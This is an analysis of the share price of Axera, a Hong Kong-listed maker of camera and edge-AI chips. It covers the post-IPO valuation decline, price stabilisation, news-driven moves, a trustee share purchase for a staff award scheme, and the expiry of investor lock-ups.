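At the July price listed in etnet's *IPO Detail* (2026), Axera was worth HK$7.8 billion, or about RMB6.7 billion, compared with RMB10.6 billion in the last private round. Each share was worth about RMB11.40, roughly half of what the private investors had paid in 2025.

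The price moved a lot between these dates. In May alone it ranged from HK$18.40 to HK$25.16, according to the June circular. A trustee buying shares for Axera's staff paid an average of HK$21.17 between 15 September and 14 October, so the price must also have risen above HK$21 at some point in that period.

By 30 November, Axera was worth HK$8.6 billion, or about nine times its sales over the twelve months to June, compared with 30 times at the offer price. Its closest rivals in cameras, Fullhan and SigmaStar, had traded at about 7 and 11 times sales in February. Investors were now valuing Axera much like an ordinary maker of camera chips, and most of the premium they had once paid for its future in cars and edge AI had gone.

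### What caused the fall?

Until it ended, CICC's support had probably been holding the share price up. The weeks after 9 March are better evidence of this than the 12% drop that day, because the shares regained most of that loss the next day, when CICC could no longer have been buying. They reached HK$27.48 late in that session, according to Stock Analysis. By 27 March the shares had lost 29%, and they had traded as low as HK$17.88 that month.

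A general fall in Chinese AI chip shares can't explain why Axera's shares fell by about a fifth in the spring. Over roughly the same period, from the end of March to the end of June, Cambricon's shares rose 146%, according to Zheng (2026), in *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double*. Cambricon isn't a close match, because it is profitable, trades in Shanghai and sells chips for data centres, but its rise shows that investors were still willing to buy shares in Chinese AI chip companies.

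Cambricon's shares then fell 31% by 10 August, while Axera's were slightly higher in mid-August than in mid-July. The two stocks don't seem to move together much.

Several other causes are plausible but unproven. Some investors may have sold ahead of August, when the cornerstone investors could start selling. Others may have decided that the offer price was too high for a camera-chip company still far from a profit.

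News reports give reasons for some of the rises, but these are mostly guesses. When the shares gained more than 9% on 16 September, 中金在线 cited two recent events, the European cars and the M9 launch, along with the half-year results, which were five weeks old. When they rose 7% on 9 November, the report cited a chip launched the month before. On 30 November they were up 5.65% by late morning. 新浪网's *爱芯元智盘中涨超5%，券商热议物理AI及商业航天投资机会* (2026) linked this to brokers' enthusiasm for robots and commercial spaceflight, although Axera doesn't make rockets.

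Thin trading is a simpler explanation for many of these moves. When the November gain was reported, only HK$3.5 million of shares, about 0.04% of the company's value, had changed hands, so one medium-sized order could have caused it.

### Axera's own purchases

On 9 August, the day it published its half-year results, Axera announced that it would spend up to RMB70 million over twelve months buying its own shares. 中金在线's *爱芯元智(00600.HK)：拟不超7000万元回购股份用于H股股份奖励计划* (2026) reports that a trustee would buy them in the market for a staff award scheme. Unlike an ordinary buyback, this doesn't reduce the number of shares, because the trustee holds them until they go to employees.

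The trustee bought 2,519,200 shares in the month to 14 October for HK$53.3 million, about two thirds of the budget. Axera Semiconductor said in its announcement that the board considered the shares undervalued and the time right to buy. By 30 November the shares were worth 31% less than the trustee had paid.

These purchases may have contributed to the rise in September, since the trustee could have been one of the largest buyers on a quiet day. It spent an average of about HK$2.6 million a day. By comparison, total trading had reached HK$19.0 million by mid-afternoon on 15 September, when the shares approached HK$18, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股爱芯元智尾盘涨超4%* (2026).

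### The lock-ups

The cornerstone investors' lock-up ended in August. The share price was higher in mid-August than in July, so the extra supply didn't cause a lasting fall. It isn't clear how many of them sold, because Hong Kong requires shareholders to report their trades only if they own at least 5% of a company, and the average cornerstone had bought about 0.5%.

The cornerstone investors had little reason to sell quickly, since selling in mid-August meant losing almost half their money. Those who waited until the autumn could sell at more than HK$21. On 30 November, the shares that the cornerstones had bought for HK$1,443 million were worth about HK$747 million.

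The next lock-up covers far more shares. From 10 February 2027, the earlier shareholders may sell 482.8 million shares, worth about HK$7.0 billion at the November price. If trading averaged HK$20 million a day, more than on any of the days described above, that would equal about 350 days of trading.

Qiu and the employee partnerships are unlikely to sell everything, and investors from the last private round would lose more than 40% if they sold at the November price. Funds that invested in 2020 probably paid much less and could still make a profit. They are also under more pressure to sell, because venture capital funds normally have to return money to their own investors after about ten years.
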